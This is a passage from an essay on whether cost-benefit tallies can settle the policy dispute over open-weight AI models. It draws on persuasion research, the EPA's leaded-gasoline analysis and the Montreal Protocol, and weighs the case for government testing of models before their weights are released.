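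Later studies cast doubt on the second part of that conclusion. Emil Persson and colleagues' *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (2021) did not find that numerical skill widened the gap. Neither did Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023), who used a large, representative American sample. Politics may still affect how people read numbers, but there is little reason to think a more expert audience would be more biased.

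Evidence can also persuade people who start out opposed to it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), showed Americans research on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. On average, supporters and opponents both shifted their views slightly toward the research they saw. But people may accept a corrected fact without changing the opinion they based on it. When Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin told Americans how many immigrants live in the country, people corrected their estimates but hardly changed their views on immigration (*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, 2019).

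A tally of the costs and benefits of open models might have a similar effect. A reader could accept a lower estimate of cybercrime damage and still support restrictions because of the risk of biological weapons. Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen groups a table of benefits, a table of harms, or both, and then asking them about the individual inputs as well as the policy, since asking only about the policy could miss the main effect.

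### Decisions that cost-benefit studies changed

In other fields, cost-benefit totals have sometimes changed policy without first persuading the public. In 1982, the Environmental Protection Agency was considering weaker limits on lead in gasoline, but three years later it cut the limit by about 90% after its economists analyzed stricter limits. Their report, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985), estimated that stricter limits would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of about $1.9 billion, including healthier children and lower car maintenance costs.

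That total left out the most disputed benefit, lower blood pressure in adults. New research suggested that lead raised blood pressure, and counting this benefit would have added nearly $6 billion. Even if critics rejected that research completely, the stricter limit's benefits would still be three times its costs.

Sunstein gives another example in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). President Reagan's economic advisers compared the costs of limiting chemicals that damage the ozone layer with the skin cancer deaths the limits would prevent. The benefits were far larger, which helped persuade a government generally hostile to regulation to support the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

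These are favorable cases. In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008), Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock found little evidence that economic analysis has a large general effect on regulatory decisions. Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey also argue that the first limits on leaded gasoline, in the early 1970s, would probably have failed a cost-benefit test because nobody had yet measured much of the harm. The data that made the 1985 study convincing came partly from the fall in people's blood lead after those limits took effect.

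Open models today are closer to leaded gasoline in the early 1970s than in 1985, when the EPA published its cost-benefit analysis. The inputs to an analysis of open models also change faster. The harm from a gram of lead stayed the same while the EPA worked, but *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how steadily more people have a reason to acquire an AI capability as the cost of reproducing it falls.

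### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the total

Opponents can use a tally to find where they disagree. Amodei and the companies behind the open letter agree that open weights increase competition, at least for some uses, and that nobody can recall weights after release. They disagree about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The answer determines much of the added harm in the basic equation, and it may differ between cybercrime and biology. Studying the two areas separately would be more useful to both sides than another estimate of what companies save.

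Opponents can also strike a bargain without agreeing on the totals. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American AI companies legal protection to cooperate on security threats if they publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. People who mainly want openness and people who mainly want security could both support this.

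Sometimes a policy is so cheap that people with very different estimates should support it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says that $60 million a year would pay for a robust government program to test AI models, including regular evaluations of Chinese ones. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per death, the program would cover its cost by preventing about seven expected deaths a year, or 0.06% of the 12,000 he estimates. Someone who thinks his estimate is 100 times too high would expect 120 deaths, and testing would need to prevent about 6% of them.

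The $60 million excludes what developers would lose through delays. Testing prevents harm only if someone acts on the result before the weights are public. Moonshot waited 11 days between releasing Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.
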